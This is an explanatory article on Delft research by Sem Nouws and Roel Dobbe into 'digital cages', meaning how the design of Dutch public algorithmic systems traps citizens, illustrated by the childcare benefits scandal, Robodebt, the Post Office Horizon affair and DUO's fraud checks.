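# Sem Nouws and Roel Dobbe on Digital Cages and the Design of Public Algorithms

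## What a digital cage is and where the idea came from

A digital cage is an information system or algorithm in government that imposes its own version of reality on officials and citizens, who cannot easily correct it. Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak, who study how bureaucracies come to exclude citizens, defined the term in 2018. Sem Nouws, Roel Dobbe and Marijn Janssen of Delft University of Technology have since used it to study how such cages arise during system design. They focus on public algorithmic systems, meaning the software that automates or supports a government decision together with the people and rules around it. The subject is especially important in the Netherlands because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office falsely accused many parents of fraud and reclaimed their benefits.

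One of the cases Peeters and Widlak studied is that of a Dutch woman whose car was registered incorrectly. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) reports that the error led to large false tax debts at several public organisations. Nobody told her about the registration, and she could not find out who had made the mistake or which organisation could correct it. Widlak and Peeters (2020), in *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, trace her problems to an error the police made in registering the car after it was stolen.

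The details match those of a Rotterdam woman whom the newspaper NRC called Saskia and whose story reached the Dutch parliament in 2018. She is very likely the same person, and if so, the parliamentary record fills in much of what happened. Thieves took her car in 1998. She reported the theft, yet fines kept coming for years. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2019), a question hour in the lower house, the opposition member Alkaya described bailiffs, a winter without heating and a mother afraid that child protection would take her child. According to the minister's written answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van leden Alkaya en Jasper van Dijk* (2020), the vehicle authority RDW first learned that she no longer had the car from her own letter in May 2011. It removed the car from her name eleven days later but refused to backdate the change. The RDW was very reluctant to alter past entries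 because other parties rely on the vehicle register, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that practice until 2017. By March 2020 the police had apologised, because nobody could establish that they had ever told her they had found the car. The minister reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Alkaya* (2020) that his talks with her about compensation had ended without agreement.

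The minister denied that a computer had caused any of this. In his account, somebody had failed to pass on a change in the car's legal status, the agencies had then communicated badly, and an RDW officer, not a program, had established each offence. He was answering for the government while a claim against it remained unsettled, but even at face value his account fits the idea of a cage quite well, because the officer relied on a register that still listed her as the owner of a car. His statement to the Tweede Kamer that the case was "unique" is harder to accept. ProDemos' *Uitwerking casus Nationale ombudsman voor docenten* (2022), teaching material on a National Ombudsman case, describes a Mrs M. whose trouble began when someone supplied false details for a vehicle registration. The agencies offered to waive her road tax and fines, but new fines kept arriving. Two cases don't show how often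 this happens.

Peeters and Widlak (2018), in *The digital cage*, studied a different register, the civil registry, from which other Dutch agencies draw personal data. Nouws and colleagues quote Peeters and Widlak's definition of a digital cage as "a highly disciplining infrastructure" in which information architecture and algorithms organise the work that written rules and procedures used to organise. Information architecture here means the databases and the links through which agencies share data. "Disciplining" means that the infrastructure narrows what officials can do and what other systems can do when they depend on its output.

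The digital cage is compared to the iron cage, the German sociologist Max Weber's image of a society that rules and procedures make ever more rational and that individuals cannot control. Both cages shut people out and hide how a decision came about, which is why writers on both refer to Franz Kafka. In Weber's bureaucracy, an official has to interpret a rule before it reaches the citizen, whereas in a digital cage the software or the record has often fixed the outcome before any official looks at the case. Another difference is that agencies are linked, so the effects of one small error can accumulate across every system that takes over the data. In the abstract of a talk for NLUUG, a Dutch association of computing professionals, Widlak wrote that "we have no idea about the consequences of an error in registration".

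### From the official at the counter to the designer

Sixteen years before the digital cage was defined, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* how computers were changing discretion, an official's freedom to fit a general rule to a particular case. Their main example is the Dutch student grant. Officials once decided each application personally, and not always well. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. The ministry began mechanising the work in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s the officer did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student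 objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the remaining staff turned to maintaining the system and linking it to others.

Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Traffic fines went through the same stages, but faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central collection agency, the CJIB, took over, and fines became fixed, whatever the circumstances. At first the CJIB, one of the agencies that later pursued Saskia, did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

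In this account, discretion passes to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a law into decision trees, because they must decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. For instance, an administrative court rejected the way the designers of the student grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses into the algorithm. A designer's misreading affects more people than an official's mistake at the counter, because it applies to everyone until somebody changes the program.

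This is also why code is less flexible than a legal text. Officials and courts can argue about what a statute requires in a case its drafters never imagined, whereas a program carries out the one interpretation written into it. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, the dissertation that gathers the Delft work, Nouws (2026) draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt for this contrast: inflexible code displaces the deliberation front-line staff use to apply rules to individual circumstances. The traffic fines complicate the point a little, since the prosecutor lost the power to reduce a fine for a missing sign partly because the new law no longer allowed it. Legislators and programmers removed the flexibility together, and Bovens and Zouridis describe the legal and software changes as each adding to the pressure for the other.

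They also saw gains. When a program makes the decision, no official looks out of the window to see who came by car. They also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported the decision-making.

In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested whether automation reduces the discretion of the officials who remain, combining a survey with factual data on 549 inspectors of the Dutch food and product safety authority. They expected inspectors who worked with automated decision support to feel less free, and therefore to apply rules more strictly and pay less attention to circumstances and other people's views. The inspectors did feel less free and apply rules more strictly, but they also took more account of the opinions of others, such as colleagues. The loss of felt freedom explained neither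 change in behaviour. De Boer and Raaphorst conclude that they found no evidence for the "curtailment" of discretion. That seems too strong, since perceived discretion fell, but their result does contradict the simple account in which software makes officials' decisions more rigid by making them feel less free.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Inspectors still visit businesses and talk to people, whereas Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under fixed legal rules, and left open whether it applied to teaching, nursing and policing. Neither study measures whether an official with discretion can still keep a citizen locked in, but the car case shows that this can happen when the rules put the record first. The RDW had kept its discretion, as the minister told the Tweede Kamer that a person there judges whether a vehicle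 has really left someone's possession. For years the agency used that discretion to protect the register from changes to past entries, with the approval of the highest administrative court.

### Technology, people and institutions

To bring such rules into the picture, the Delft authors turned to a model that the organisation scholar Wanda Orlikowski published in 1992. It builds on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who held that social rules shape what people do and that people, by acting, keep those rules alive or change them. Orlikowski added technology. Her model has three components: a technical artefact, human agents and institutions, which here means social rules, formal or informal, and not organisations. A system made up of all three is socio-technical. Nouws and colleagues take four interactions from the model, and the history of the student grants offers an illustration of each:

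- Technology mediates human action. The grants officer of the early 1980s could in practice only accept or reject what the computer proposed.
- The use of technology reinforces or changes institutions. Automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, and the 1986 law then laid down the assessment in elaborate detail.
- People make technology. Somebody chose how the algorithm would treat travel expenses.
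- Institutions structure human action. Designers can easily turn a law into a decision tree if it has the form "if this, then that", and much less easily if it lists interests for an official to weigh.

Because these interactions combine, nobody controls the whole course of a system, and the system can have effects that nobody intended. Nouws and colleagues treat digital cages as such unintended effects. They acknowledge that this is an assumption and that a government might also build a cage on purpose.

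Nouws and Dobbe thought earlier research on digital cages covered some parts of the model and neglected others. Studies of how officials lose discretion examine how technology mediates action. Other studies examine how using technology changes institutions, for example by encouraging the belief that an algorithm can solve a social problem once someone has defined it neatly. Few studies had examined how people make these systems and how institutions influence that work. Researchers could therefore describe what a cage does to a citizen without explaining how it came to exist, which is of limited use to a public body that wants to avoid building one.

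Earlier work had filled part of this gap. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis identified designers as the new holders of discretion and asked who checks them. Nouws and colleagues also cite research on how data analysts and policy-makers deal with each other, but they found no study that used the socio-technical view to explain digital cages in particular by examining design practices, the recurring ways in which the people who shape a system work together and make choices.

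The three authors came to the idea from different backgrounds. Nouws trained in complex systems engineering at Delft and defended his dissertation there in January 2026, supervised by Janssen and Dobbe. Janssen had written with George Kuk in 2016 about "technocratic governance", their name for the belief that social problems can be neatly solved. Dobbe trained as a control engineer, earned a doctorate at Berkeley and was a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute in New York, according to his TU Delft profile. He brought an interest in system safety, an engineering field that treats accidents as failures to control a whole system.

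Dobbe had also made a more general argument about design, with Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It begins with words such as "safe", which are vague and whose meaning people dispute for political as well as technical reasons. Developers often settle the matter by picking a definition that a program can compute. In a fraud check, for example, somebody has to decide what counts as a sign of fraud and how many innocent people the check may flag. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve such questions, which call for deliberation, including with the people the system will affect. Those people need channels through which they can dissent and have developers act on what they say. Nouws and colleagues take up both points and suggest dissent channels as one way for citizens to influence public algorithmic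 systems. The 2021 argument is conceptual and concerns AI development in general. It gives a reason to observe civil servants and developers at work on a government system, but Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz had not done so.

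## 2020 to 2022: how Dutch public bodies designed their algorithms

Between March and December 2020, the Delft researchers observed ten online meetings of a consortium of Dutch public bodies that wanted more control over their own algorithms. Nouws and colleagues list five municipalities, three provinces and three executive agencies, with support from the interior ministry. TU Delft's project page, *Public control over public algorithmic systems*, gives the number as 13, which fits a later list by Nouws that includes a fourth agency and the ministry. The members were drafting four instruments: a public register of algorithms, conditions for buying algorithms from suppliers, a governance framework for developing and using them, and guidance for officials who handle citizens' objections. The researchers wanted to hear how the members' organisations designed systems, which the members had to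 discuss to draft these instruments.

The researchers then interviewed four project leaders for 90 minutes each. One was a lead developer, and the other three were policymakers concerned with whether systems met rules on matters such as privacy, security and ethics. The researchers based their questions and analysis on the Institutional Analysis and Development framework of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how groups make rules for managing what they share. Its basic unit is the "action situation", in which people in different positions interact and produce a joint outcome. A researcher asks what each person may do, what each knows and how much control each has over the result, and then looks for the rules and attitudes that explain the pattern. In a project for a fraud check, for instance, it matters whether the privacy officer can stop the project. The researchers used this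 framework to identify actions and institutions in their notes and transcripts, and Orlikowski's model to work out how these affected one another.

Nouws and Dobbe listened to people talk about design but did not watch anyone design a system. All the organisations were Dutch and already worried about harm from algorithms. Nouws describes the members as front-runners, and small municipalities with few resources did not take part. The researchers also did not trace an actual cage back to any of these organisations. They heard about the four design practices from the people involved, but inferred the link between each practice and a cage themselves.

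### Four design practices

Three groups shared the design work, and how they divided it narrowed the focus to technology. The department that needed a system ordered it; Dutch officials use the English term "the business" for this department. An IT or data team, or an outside supplier, built the system, and compliance staff checked it. The ordering department formally set the goals, but it relied on the IT team to explain what was possible, so the IT team came to lead without anyone deciding that it should. The IT team also built systems for departments that knew little about each other's projects, which made it their natural go-between.

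Suppliers gained a similar position. One interviewee explained that contracts include policy goals, but that officials "fully trust the developer to do the translation" into an algorithm. Bovens and Zouridis had located the new discretion in that translation, so a public body that outsources it hands part of its discretion to a company. Compliance staff could object, but they usually heard about a project only after the organisation had spent a good deal on it. "The money is at 'the business', we cannot stop them," one of them said. Three of the four interviewees worked in compliance, so this part of the account comes mainly from the staff who felt overruled.

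Nouws and colleagues argue that this division of work helps to build digital cages because engineers try to improve the model, for instance its accuracy, and overlook remedies outside it. Public bodies tended not to explore rules protecting officials' freedom to depart from the computer's output, which could give citizens a way out.

The organisations also lacked a normative basis, meaning an agreed view of which values a system should serve and which should give way when they conflict. Consortium members often discussed the need for values in design without acknowledging that values can conflict. Officials therefore decided these questions case by case. Politicians gave little direction and mostly reacted to events. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drew their attention to privacy, and the childcare benefits scandal drew it to transparency. Citizens usually did not know that an algorithm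 had played a part in a decision, so they could put little pressure on politicians.

Choosing how much of a decision to formalise, and how much responsibility to leave with the citizen, is political. If engineers make these choices without seeing them as political, nobody weighs the possible harm in advance, and the people who might have foreseen it are left out of the discussion. Nouws and Dobbe add that, without public debate, a government that wanted a strict system for strategic reasons could hide those reasons.

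Whether a project team noticed any of this depended on who was in it. One interviewee praised colleagues on a project who had asked themselves "why do I program these choices in this model?" The interviewees thought most staff regarded algorithms as simple, objective tools. Some departments did not recognise that products they used were algorithmic systems, or did not know what else an application affected. People who do not believe their system could become a cage have little reason to redesign it and may well resist compliance checks. This is the least secure of the four findings because it rests on what interviewees thought of their colleagues, whose knowledge the researchers did not test.

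Finally, the organisations treated design as a linear process. Their governance documents showed separate steps with one-way arrows between them. One team developed a system and another used it, and designers met front-line officials mostly to train them. Two municipalities were trying other approaches, with one developing complex systems in short, repeated cycles and the other bringing all the disciplines together from the start. Even so, the consortium kept returning to a linear scheme because it seemed "workable". Systems did change after their introduction, but mostly because a department wanted another technical feature. Nobody kept an overview of these changes, so people could lose sight of what a system was for.

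A linear design process has no step for feeding citizens' objections back into the design. When someone successfully objected to a wrong decision, the organisation corrected that decision but had no procedure for checking whether the same fault had affected other people or whether the system needed a redesign. The consortium also could not agree on what counted as a substantial change to a system, although it needed a definition to know when a register entry was out of date.

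Of the four practices, this one leads most directly to a digital cage. If the fault is in shared code or a shared record, it continues to affect everyone who does not object. It may even affect a person again after they win their objection, much as Mrs M. kept receiving new fines.

### The four instruments and the algorithm register

The consortium's stated aim was "public control", meaning that society "has insight in and has a say about algorithms". Nouws judged the finished instruments against that aim, using the documents, the meetings and the four interviews.

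The conditions for suppliers probably brought the clearest gain. Public bodies had often been unable to get the information they needed to audit algorithms they had bought, and the conditions oblige suppliers to provide it. One municipality had already drawn up a list of conditions, which the consortium tested in real cases. The conditions did not change the supplier's role in translating policy into code. They contained no strict quality standards, which one interviewee considered unattainable for so many kinds of system, and they barely covered who is responsible for unintended harm.

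The governance framework combined legal, ethical and technical requirements and listed the tasks that someone in each organisation had to take on. The leader of a data science team welcomed this, because developers who know the limits can be creative within them. But the framework still presented a system's life cycle as linear, though now with some feedback arrows, and still separated client from supplier. It gave detailed instructions on the law but only abstract ones on democratic legitimacy. It also listed values without addressing the conflicts between them, which the members considered a matter for politicians.

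The guidance on objections helped officials ask the right questions about an algorithm's part in a decision. While working on it, the members realised that the objection procedure itself needed to change, because it begins only after a decision and deals with one case at a time. They could not change the procedure, and Nouws found no mention of the guidance in later policy documents.

The consortium produced a standard description for the register that covers a system's purpose and the rules behind it as well as the software, which encourages officials to look beyond the code. But the members never settled whom the register was for, and a citizen preparing an appeal needs different information from an official keeping an inventory. Some colleagues feared extra work or public commotion. Members also found it hard to collect all the algorithms their own organisations used.

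Nouws and colleagues conclude that the instruments preserved the way of working that had made them necessary. Each dealt with one aspect of a system, and most did so by improving the flow of information. None changed who made the design choices, and none guaranteed citizens a say before a system came into use. Concern for citizens was the main reason for the programme, but its focus gradually shifted to the daily work of civil servants.

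The criticism is convincing, but it sets a high standard for a consortium that had planned "minimal viable products" and had no mandate to reorganise its members. Several organisations adopted the procurement conditions because they fitted existing procedures, which is also why they brought little change. Even the gains are unproven in practice, because the researchers did not examine whether systems designed under any of the four instruments treated citizens better.

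The government launched a national algorithm register in 2022. By 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), 513 organisations had joined and the register held 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any and Gouda had not joined. The dashboard doesn't give the total number of algorithms that public bodies use, so its figures can't be used to judge how complete the register is.

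Parliament had asked whether the law should require registration of algorithms. In September 2025, the state secretary for the interior answered by letter that it was too early for such a duty (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He preferred agreements between public bodies and a governance framework that auditors could test, and he asked the government's audit service to check the quality and completeness of the entries.

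In October 2025 the government told parliament that central government would register its risk-selection algorithms, which select people or cases for closer checks, by the end of 2026. It repeated that deadline in July 2026 in another letter to parliament, the DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). Register entries may omit selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. Parliament had also wanted the government to inform people individually whenever such a selection led to a decision about them, but the government was waiting for research on algorithmic decisions and administrative law. A citizen can therefore learn from the register that an agency uses a risk model, but to contest a decision she may also need to know that the model selected her.

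### The assumptions behind the practices

Four interviews are weak evidence for claims about how government designs algorithms, so Nouws interviewed 20 more people who had helped design such systems at two municipalities, a province and a national executive agency. All but the agency had belonged to the consortium. One municipality's system checked addresses in public registers to support fraud detection, and the other's selected benefit recipients for a meeting with a caseworker. The province used algorithms to look for areas suitable for sustainable energy, and the agency used them to decide which cases to examine or sites to visit. The interviewees included data scientists, external developers, policy staff and legal and privacy specialists, and Nouws asked them to describe a design project in chronological order. About half a year later, he presented preliminary results to staff from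 two of the organisations and to a group of data science consultants within government so that they could correct him.

According to these interviews, projects often stalled while people waited for each other. One team was discussing permission to use certain data when the department head left the job. A successor arrived a month later and then had to catch up. Developers worked in cycles of a few weeks, which lawyers and policy specialists found hard to follow because they worked to a different timetable.

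Politicians' interest tended to follow bad publicity. At one organisation, an auditor had found that an algorithmic system produced discriminatory outcomes. After the negative coverage, "political sensitivity" became an important reason for design choices. Difficult questions could also go to someone without the authority to answer them. A legal adviser who had to complete part of an ethics assessment told Nouws that "the question is assigned to me, but I cannot answer it". Participants in one of the later workshops still saw a benefit in such assessments because they gave individual officials a way to voice doubts.

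Nouws infers two assumptions from this. The technocratic one is that experts can solve public problems with the right technical method, so politics has little to add. He sees it in the view of algorithms as neutral automation, in the leading role of IT teams and in the tidy schemes for the design process. The businesslike one is that government should work like a private company. He traces it to New Public Management, a reform movement that broke large public bodies into smaller units and separated those who buy services from those who provide them. Officials spoke of "clients" and "product owners", and some organisations held that government should not disrupt markets by making what a company could supply.

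These assumptions partly conflict, because a businesslike arrangement leaves decisions to the client and a technocratic one leaves them to the expert. The interviews suggest a compromise in which the client kept formal authority to decide while the developers made many of the important choices.

The two assumptions are Nouws's interpretation and did not come directly from his interviewees. He listed 17 institutions and 18 attitudes and looked for similarities with published accounts of technocracy and New Public Management. With so many items, some will match almost any theory. For example, he counts the separation between departments as an effect of New Public Management, although bureaucracies had separate departments long before it. The case for a businesslike assumption is stronger where officials described work within their own organisation in terms of buying and selling.

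Nouws also changed his explanation of why such practices persisted. He began with the "institutional void", which the political scientist Maarten Hajer had described in 2003 as a lack of clear rules for conducting politics and agreeing on policy. Liesbet van Zoonen applied the term in 2020 to the use of data in Dutch social policy. On this view, officials improvised because nobody had yet worked out how to make political choices about algorithms. In his conclusions, Nouws argues that "institutional neglect" describes the problem better. Institutions that protect democracy and the rule of law already exist, but people do not uphold them when they design algorithms, and they rarely reflect on their role as designers. During the research, he often had to explain to public organisations which activities of their officials and politicians counted as design.

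The distinction matters because the remedy for a void is new rules, while the remedy for neglect is for officials and politicians to use the rules they have, perhaps with training. Much of the evidence points to neglect. The law can require a project to involve a privacy officer, yet compliance staff often came in too late to change much, and elected politicians could have set limits but seldom did. The older idea of a void better explains why successful objections did not lead to redesigns, since the organisations had no procedure for this that anyone could have neglected.

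## 2022 to 2025: how design choices turn into harm to citizens

By 2023 the Delft group was treating the link between design and harm as more or less established. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Emergent Harms in the Design Process*, Nouws, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues (2023) wrote that harms to citizens "partly emerge from choices and interactions in the design process". They cited the group's own 2022 paper, which had inferred the link from how officials described their work. Supporting the claim properly meant starting with harmed citizens and tracing the harm back to the design. The group did this using ideas from system safety and from legal philosophy on the arbitrary use of power.

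### Why a model cannot be safe by itself

Engineers developed system safety for aircraft, spacecraft and other machines that software helps to control. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) takes seven lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped pioneer the field. The most basic is that a system can do damage even when every part works as specified, because damage can come from the way the parts interact.

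Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust it until its predictions pass a statistical test of fairness. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next version. Adjusting the model alone cannot break that loop. Safety is therefore an "emergent" property of the whole system, not of any single part. Dobbe wrote that "A knife cannot be safe, neither can an AI model" in the abstract of a talk for the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*.

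Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside circumstances are bad enough. Designers cannot control those circumstances, so they can try to keep the system out of that state by imposing constraints. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, give the example of a passenger train that cannot move while a door is open. A constraint can also be a rule for people. An agency could forbid its staff to reclaim a benefit solely on the basis of a risk score.

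Whoever enforces a constraint, whether an official, a program or both, needs a goal that includes the constraint, the power to act, a way to observe the state of the system, and a model of how the process works. Dobbe applied these requirements to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax office had the power to act, but it based its decisions on illegitimate data, had no safeguard against false accusations and had no model of what an accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that if the designers had considered the effects on a household's finances and health, they could have formulated constraints that ruled out unjustified accusations.

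Constraints also weaken over time, because people under pressure to cut costs relax them, especially when nothing has gone wrong for a while. The system then gradually becomes riskier. Designers therefore need audits, investigations and reporting systems to learn when practice has departed from the plan. The Dutch organisations' linear design process lacked this kind of feedback.

Dobbe has also applied the argument to the debate on AI safety, much of which concerns general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece written just after the British government hosted the summit, he called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron, because nobody can specify everything that such flexible software should and should not do. He expected certification mainly to help companies keep their products secret. In *AI Safety is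 Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticised the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, for concentrating on technical remedies, although he welcomed its mention of system safety. The experts had concluded that technical approaches "can help manage risks" despite serious limitations, and one can defend model testing on the same grounds. Even without proving a model safe, a test before release can reveal that it is able to help with a dangerous task. At that stage, nobody can yet analyse the thousands of settings in which people will use the model. Dobbe also dismissed scenarios of superintelligence as science fiction, which is odd because he advocates system safety, a discipline that looks for hazards before accidents happen. His argument is much stronger for a model used in a particular public office, where staff, records and rules help to determine what happens to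 a citizen.

### The childcare benefits scandal as a failure of control

The scandal had political as well as technical origins. A reform in 2005 made the tax office responsible for childcare benefits, and a fraud case around 2013 led politicians to demand tougher enforcement. Parents who made even small mistakes had to repay everything they had received, which the Council of State allowed. The tax office also used a risk model to select parents for checks. Citing research by Peeters and Widlak, Nouws reports that its developers had trained it on old applications in which errors and omissions, even innocent ones, counted as fraud. The model also relied on characteristics such as foreign-sounding names, and caseworkers saw the score without the reasons for it. According to Dobbe's 2022 chapter, the tax office wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

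In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, presented at a conference in 2025, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe used Leveson's method for a hazard analysis of the tax office. In this method, the analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who controls what, and looks for control actions that are missing, wrong or badly timed. They found three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other accidents.

Divisions handled fraud signals without enough coordination. Several could enter and change signals in a central database, each by its own standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had entered a signal, changed it or acted on it. A monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence also created a feedback loop. Once someone was on the list, the risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the tax office also used data from the list to train and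 test these models. Suspicion thus led to more checks, which made a further finding of fraud more likely, whether or not it was correct. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

The third mechanism concerned a mark, "1x1", which meant that a caseworker should assess the person's case individually. Staff at the national debt collection centre thought it meant proven fraud, so they refused parents who had the mark a personal payment plan. Parents could be treated as fraudsters without anyone having decided that they were, because the two offices understood the mark differently. This comes very close to Peeters and Widlak's idea of a digital cage.

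The two-page conference paper follows a longer analysis in a master's thesis that Dobbe supervised. Enbergs (2024), in *Controlling the Point of Emergence*, identified six hazards and derived a set of constraints from each:

| Hazard | What failed | A constraint to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The process and its models misclassify citizens | Staff shared signals before verifying them, and no log recorded how anyone reached a decision | Staff verify signals before processing them |
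| Citizens have no support | The debt collection centre had no appeal process for people it considered fraudsters | Citizens can seek help that takes account of their circumstances |
| Other agencies receive unreliable data | The benefits division sent out unverified signals | A recovery process limits the damage from a wrong classification |
| The system cannot recover from a failure | No recovery plan existed, although several people had raised concerns | A protocol brings the system back to a safe state |
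| Faults persist | Requests for changes took a long time, and developers had too few resources | Money and staff for improvement remain available |
| Staff do not know whether the system is safe | Later stages of the process sent too little feedback to earlier ones | Staff measure the system's state at key stages |

Enbergs distinguishes four levels at which people can intervene: policy, organisation, technology and daily operation. In this case, politicians could have limited how much the tax office could reclaim. Managers could have made sure every division read "1x1" the same way, and developers could have stopped training models on the monitoring list. Caseworkers could have held signals back until someone had verified them. His main proposal is to write down the assumptions behind a system and check regularly whether they still hold. For example, an agency that assumes its debt collectors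 understand a mark would have to ask them from time to time whether they do.

The analysis explains well how separate offices could ruin a family without any one office seeing the whole process. It is weaker as a reconstruction of causes. Leveson has a separate method for investigating accidents, but Enbergs chose the one for designing safer systems because he wanted lessons for future projects. He worked largely from existing investigations by the consultancies KPMG and PwC. He also treated policy mostly as a given condition outside the system, since designers could not change it. That approach is reasonable for a designer, but it makes the full-repayment rule peripheral to the analysis, even though this rule turned a wrong classification into a crushing debt.

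### What public professionals notice

Delfos and colleagues wanted to know whether people who work with machine learning in Dutch government already think in terms of system safety. They interviewed twelve professionals from ten organisations. Half worked for agencies that used machine learning and half for bodies that supervised its use. The interviewers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them. Two researchers coded 328 quotations from the transcripts and grouped the risks into five categories: complex organisations, a weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and complex systems.

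Many of the answers concerned people and organisations. Two interviewees described a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions until all the agencies involved met and discovered that the agency receiving the data understood it differently from the agency that supplied it. Others complained that with checklists "people stop thinking", or said that organisations that were open about their algorithms got the most criticism. One recalled a mistake that provoked a strong political reaction and still discouraged openness four years later.

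The interviewees omitted or gave little emphasis to four ideas from system safety. They did not formulate explicit safety goals and constraints. They knew that bias could originate outside a model but still expected to fix it inside the model. They said little about a control structure from parliament to the caseworker, and they did not mention the drift towards higher risk. In TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024), Delfos advises deciding in advance which accidents a system must not cause.

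Delfos and colleagues conclude that their observations support the use of systems theory, but this was an easy test. They took their first set of codes from that theory, and hardly anyone would deny that an algorithm's context matters. Topics that went unmentioned are also hard to interpret, because an official may work with safety constraints every day without bringing them up when asked about "the risks". The study is better evidence of what these professionals worry about than of what their organisations do.

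### Three more scandals

Centrelink, Australia's national income support agency, wanted to recover overpaid unemployment benefits through its Robodebt scheme. The program, which needed no machine learning, divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the benefit the person had received each fortnight.

In an invented example, a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Dividing A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so the program credits her with A$13,000 for the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have ruled it out, she appears to owe A$6,500. The average would have been right if she had earned the same total evenly over the year, so the method failed for people with irregular work,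 who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Centrelink left recipients to find such errors. It removed the human check on the calculations and asked people for income details going back seven years, which former employers could not always supply. It did not tell them where to appeal. According to the research Nouws reviewed, when somebody appealed anyway, Centrelink settled the case, which halted the legal procedure. The scheme ended after a Federal Court ruling, and the government had to compensate victims after a class action.

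The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, and its bugs produced false shortfalls at local branches. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as theft and prosecuted the people who ran the branches, and courts presumed that computers worked properly. Because the Post Office handled each complaint separately, the accused did not know how many others had the same problem.

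DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used an algorithm and then its own staff to select students for home visits, on the suspicion that they had falsely claimed to live away from their parents. In 2023 it emerged that the selection was discriminatory and that DUO had never tested it for bias. Courts annulled most of the accusations, but for years DUO did not re-examine the system in response.

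### From arbitrary conduct to a Kafkaesque situation

Protecting people from arbitrary power is a central purpose of the rule of law. Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, argue that legal thinking on the subject has paid too little attention to technology. They take four forms of arbitrary conduct from the legal scholars Martin Krygier, Elaine Mak and Sanne Taekema and describe how each can arise in a public algorithmic system. In his dissertation, Nouws applies them to the four scandals.

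Power is arbitrary when people use it according to their own will instead of rules and sound arguments. Robodebt is an example if its designers knowingly departed from existing welfare policy by averaging incomes. Power is also arbitrary when those affected cannot contest it, as when the Post Office's victims faced a legal presumption that the software behind the evidence was reliable. It is arbitrary, too, when people cannot understand or predict how officials will use it. In the childcare benefits scandal, even the tax office did not understand the reasoning behind its own decisions. A decision can also be arbitrary because it is unfair in the particular case, as when DUO's biased selection exposed some students to suspicion for reasons unrelated to where they lived. Most of the scandals show several of these forms.

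Nouws argues that such conduct puts citizens in a Kafkaesque situation, where they cannot make sense of the system or find anyone who will correct it. They may eventually give up, as did many people accused under Robodebt, who paid because appeals had a reputation for being hopeless. This situation leads to debt, illness and damaged reputations. He calls the citizen's experience of being trapped "algorithmic Kafka". The older term, "digital cage", describes the system that traps them. He separates harms from their causes because many lists of algorithmic harms mix the two, which makes it harder to see what designers are responsible for.

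He then describes two routes from design to arbitrary conduct. In one, designers use their own power arbitrarily. When they settle conflicts between values without a political mandate, as often happened in the Dutch organisations, citizens are subject to the preferences of people they cannot hold to account. Politicians can also cause this by agreeing on a compromise that makes no sense in practice, which leaves designers to work out what it means.

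The other route to harm does not require abuse of power. Specialists design the software, the rules and the working procedures separately, and the parts do not fit together. In Britain, the law presumed that computers were reliable, but the software in question had known bugs. In the DUO case, the objection procedure corrected one decision at a time, but the fault was in a selection method that affected many students.

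Enbergs's thesis contains some of the best evidence for this second route, because it draws on design documents for the Dutch fraud database. The division for small and medium-sized businesses owned the database, but several other divisions used it for different purposes. A 2013 specification by the supplier Capgemini listed 225 use cases, and Enbergs found a clear lack of built-in controls on safety and data quality. The documents show poor coordination at the design stage, but not how many false accusations better coordination would have prevented.

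### Hindsight and intended harm

The connection with design is less direct for the other scandals. Nouws relied on published studies and reports, which he acknowledges do not make fully clear what part citizens had in the design choices. He inferred the two routes by combining these accounts with what he had learned about design in other organisations.

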